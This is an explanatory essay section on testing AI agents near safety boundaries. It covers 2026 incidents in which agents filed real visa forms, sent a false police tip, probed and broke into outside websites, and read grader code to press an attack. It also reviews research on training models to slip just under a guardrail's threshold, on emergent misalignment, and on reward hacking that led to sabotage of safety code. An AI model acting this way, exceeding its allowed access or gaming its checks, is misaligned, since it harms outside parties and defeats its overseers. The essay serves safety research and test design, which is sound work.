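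Tests unrelated to hacking can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, which the company didn't name. *The New York Times*, which Willison quotes, learned from two sources that agents had filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's site. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and 19 to August. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. If so, the test needed a rule to stop whenever the practice site didn't load.

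The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model could therefore obey every written constraint on its actions and still cause harm. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

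Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three incidents in October 2026 during an alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but they accessed no private data. The agents reached the live site, so the evaluation had no working barrier to stop them. The evaluation tested alignment rather than hacking skill, so precautions that cover only cybersecurity tests are too narrow.

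### Training against a filter

A developer can push a model toward the boundary by training it to get past a guardrail. Suppose a guardrail scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and blocks anything at 0.5 or above, and training penalizes every blocked answer. The model can then avoid the penalty by moving an answer from 0.7 to 0.49, and it gains nothing more by moving it to 0.1. If the scores are accurate probabilities, almost half of the answers at 0.49 are unsafe, and all of them reach users.

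Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, prove that the threshold is the worst place for an answer to be. Let t be the guardrail's score, U₀(t) the value of showing the answer and U₁(t) the value of blocking it. They assume that a higher score never makes showing the answer better or blocking it worse, and that the threshold τ is where the two values are equal. The guardrail then always picks the better option, so the value of the whole system is:

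U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}

Below τ, the system's value equals U₀, which can only fall as t rises toward τ. Above τ, it equals U₁, which can only rise as t rises further. The value is therefore lowest at τ.

For example, suppose that showing an unsafe answer and blocking a safe one each do 1 unit of harm. If an answer has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the guardrail shows it, and the expected harm is 0.1. At 90%, the guardrail blocks the answer, and the expected harm is again 0.1. At 50%, the expected harm is 0.5 whether the guardrail shows the answer or blocks it.

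Ball and Haupt's training method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards answers that are useful and far from the threshold:

reward = usefulness + |t − 0.5|

A separate model scores usefulness. The second term is as large for a blatantly unsafe answer as for a clearly safe one, because the guardrail can classify both with confidence. Treating the two equally makes sense only while the guardrail is running. If someone removes it, nothing stops the blatantly unsafe answers from reaching users.

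It also matters that Boundary Guidance measures distance from 0.5. If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as an over-refusal, the best threshold is 0.05, as in the rule for when to refuse. An answer at 0.05 is then exactly on the threshold, the worst place for it to be, but Boundary Guidance would give it 0.45 out of a possible 0.5 for distance.

The researchers trained four open models on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into complying), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 scored the answers that got through the guardrail. A blocked answer automatically received the lowest score for helpfulness and the best for harmlessness. The table shows scores before and after training. The last column gives helpfulness when the reward left out usefulness.

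| Model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Helpfulness, trained on the guardrail score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 → 2.26 | 0.27 → 0.17 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 → 2.66 | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 → 2.71 | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.80 |

Harmfulness fell in all four models. Only the largest became less helpful, and that loss could be due to chance. Without the usefulness term, the three larger models stayed helpful, but the smallest became nearly useless, with its helpfulness on harmless prompts dropping from 3.14 to 1.24. Its harmfulness fell to 0.01, so a developer who looked only at that score would have considered the training a success. This probably happened because an empty or evasive answer is also far from the threshold.

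These results compare each model with its untrained version, not with one trained to avoid the guardrail. They support Boundary Guidance as a method, but they don't measure how far ordinary training against a filter moves answers toward the boundary. Jailbreaks also counted for about half of the overall scores, far more than their share of ordinary use.

### Training on violations

Some data from near the boundary shows a model doing something unacceptable, and a model that learns to imitate it may also misbehave in unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and gave no warning. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans,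 while the original model gave none.

The misalignment disappeared when the examples had an innocent explanation. In one control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples answered the open questions normally. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The trained model then seemed normal until a question included the phrase, so a developer who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed the problem. An expanded version of the study, which *Nature* published in 2026, reported misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases.

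In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in more realistic training. They trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and when they later asked it to work on safety research code, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut its misbehavior elsewhere by 75% to 90%, although it still cheated. As with the security class, the harm depended largely on what the training implied about the behavior.

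Developers may also be able to reverse the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored good behavior with further training on a few hundred harmless examples.

The 2026 incidents provide mixed evidence from outside such experiments. OpenAI found that during a training run for the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behavior, which the company says may have contributed to the incident. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training transcripts too, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced it. Neither company retrained its model without the suspect examples, which would have directly tested whether those examples caused the incidents.

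Developers can still use violations in some training data, because a guardrail that learns to label leaks, or a model that learns to refuse to leak, is not learning to produce them. The danger is greatest when an agent crosses the boundary, completes its task and receives a reward. Developers who let an agent explore should therefore withhold the reward from any run that includes a violation, even if the result is useful.

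### Data that also helps attackers

A detailed record of which requests a system refuses and which it answers helps anyone who wants to get around the refusals. Matched pairs of requests are especially revealing because each pair isolates the detail that separates a refusal from an answer. Collections of successful red-team prompts also help them until developers fix the weaknesses those prompts exploit.

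A guardrail score that shows how close a request is to the limit can reveal as much as the guardrail's rules. It lets a careful agent approach the limit without crossing it, but it would also show an attacker whether a change had moved a request closer to approval. Developers can keep the scores in internal logs and give users only the decision and a general reason. They can also limit repeated attempts, since even yes-or-no answers let someone narrow down a threshold quickly.

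The model under test may also use published details. Some of OpenAI's agents read the paper and code for ExploitGym to work out how it graded them, and what they learned led them to continue the attack.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's conclusions. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and so gave less detail about each case. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could build on its analysis. A reasonable compromise is to publish error rates and general categories of failure, and to share the exact cases only with people who need them to fix or verify something.

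### The case for testing anyway

If developers stopped testing near the boundary, many of the same failures would first appear in ordinary use. A failure that occurs once in 20,000 runs would happen about 500 times in 10 million real tasks, to people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. A test of 1,000 runs would have only a 5% chance of finding it, so developers need large or well-targeted tests, and both create more opportunities for an accident.

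The 2026 incidents strengthen this argument in one respect, since Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The company found it only by reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and has since added checks that look for such behavior directly. It also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack and other safeguards are active.

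Experts who spoke to Scientific American also objected to the precautions rather than the testing. Joshua Saxe, who has worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called OpenAI's tests "totally normal" and said the models' abilities had changed. A test setup that was adequate for a weaker model may not contain a stronger one, so developers need to review the setup for each new model.

### Safeguards for a boundary test

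Before each test, testers should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and cancel the test if they succeed. They should repeat this check after every repair, since OpenAI's agents got back online as soon as staff had rebuilt the software service. Telling the model in the prompt that it has no internet access does not prevent access. In Anthropic's tests, that statement was also false, and the models cited it as evidence that real systems were simulated. Testers should also make sure that no fictional target shares its name with a real organization.

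**Live monitoring.** OpenAI's agents first got online 54 days before the alert that exposed the break-in. Random spot checks would rarely have found Anthropic's incidents, because the six runs in its first report were about one in 23,500. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, rather than each step in isolation, should be standard. The monitor also shouldn't rely too heavily on the model's explanations. A new monitor that Anthropic ran on the old transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught the behavior.

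Developers turn off some safeguards during tests to measure what a model can do, but they can leave others on. A monitor that blocks only traffic leaving the test environment would protect outsiders without affecting how the model performs inside it.

Testers cannot get permission from the owners of randomly chosen webpages, so tests like Haiku 4.5's should use copies of sites. Even activity that breaches nothing burdens other people. The Wikimedia Foundation, quoted by Willison, found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police responded by pointing out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families." When a test must use a live service, its operator should agree to the plan beforehand and know whom to call. If something goes wrong, the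 tester should promptly tell everyone affected, even if no law requires it.

An agent needs an acceptable way to give up. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. In OpenAI's incident, most of the tasks the agents discussed were ones its models had never solved, and the agents driving the incident used very large amounts of reasoning. Testers can let an agent report without penalty that a task is impossible, and they can limit how long it may try. They also need a rule for the whole test program, such as halting every run after one confirmed contact with an outside system. Willison quotes OpenAI's strategy chief as saying that staff can now stop training immediately if a model misuses internet access.

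Suppose the developer of the office agent wants to know whether it would send salary files to an outside contractor. The developer can fill a test folder with invented salaries, so that no real ones are exposed if a message gets out, and use a mail server that delivers every message to a local folder. A tester plays the contractor. Before the test, the tester tries to send an email to an outside account and confirms that it doesn't arrive. The agent has an hour for each task and can hand it back unfinished. Any attempt to connect to another server ends the run and alerts the developer.
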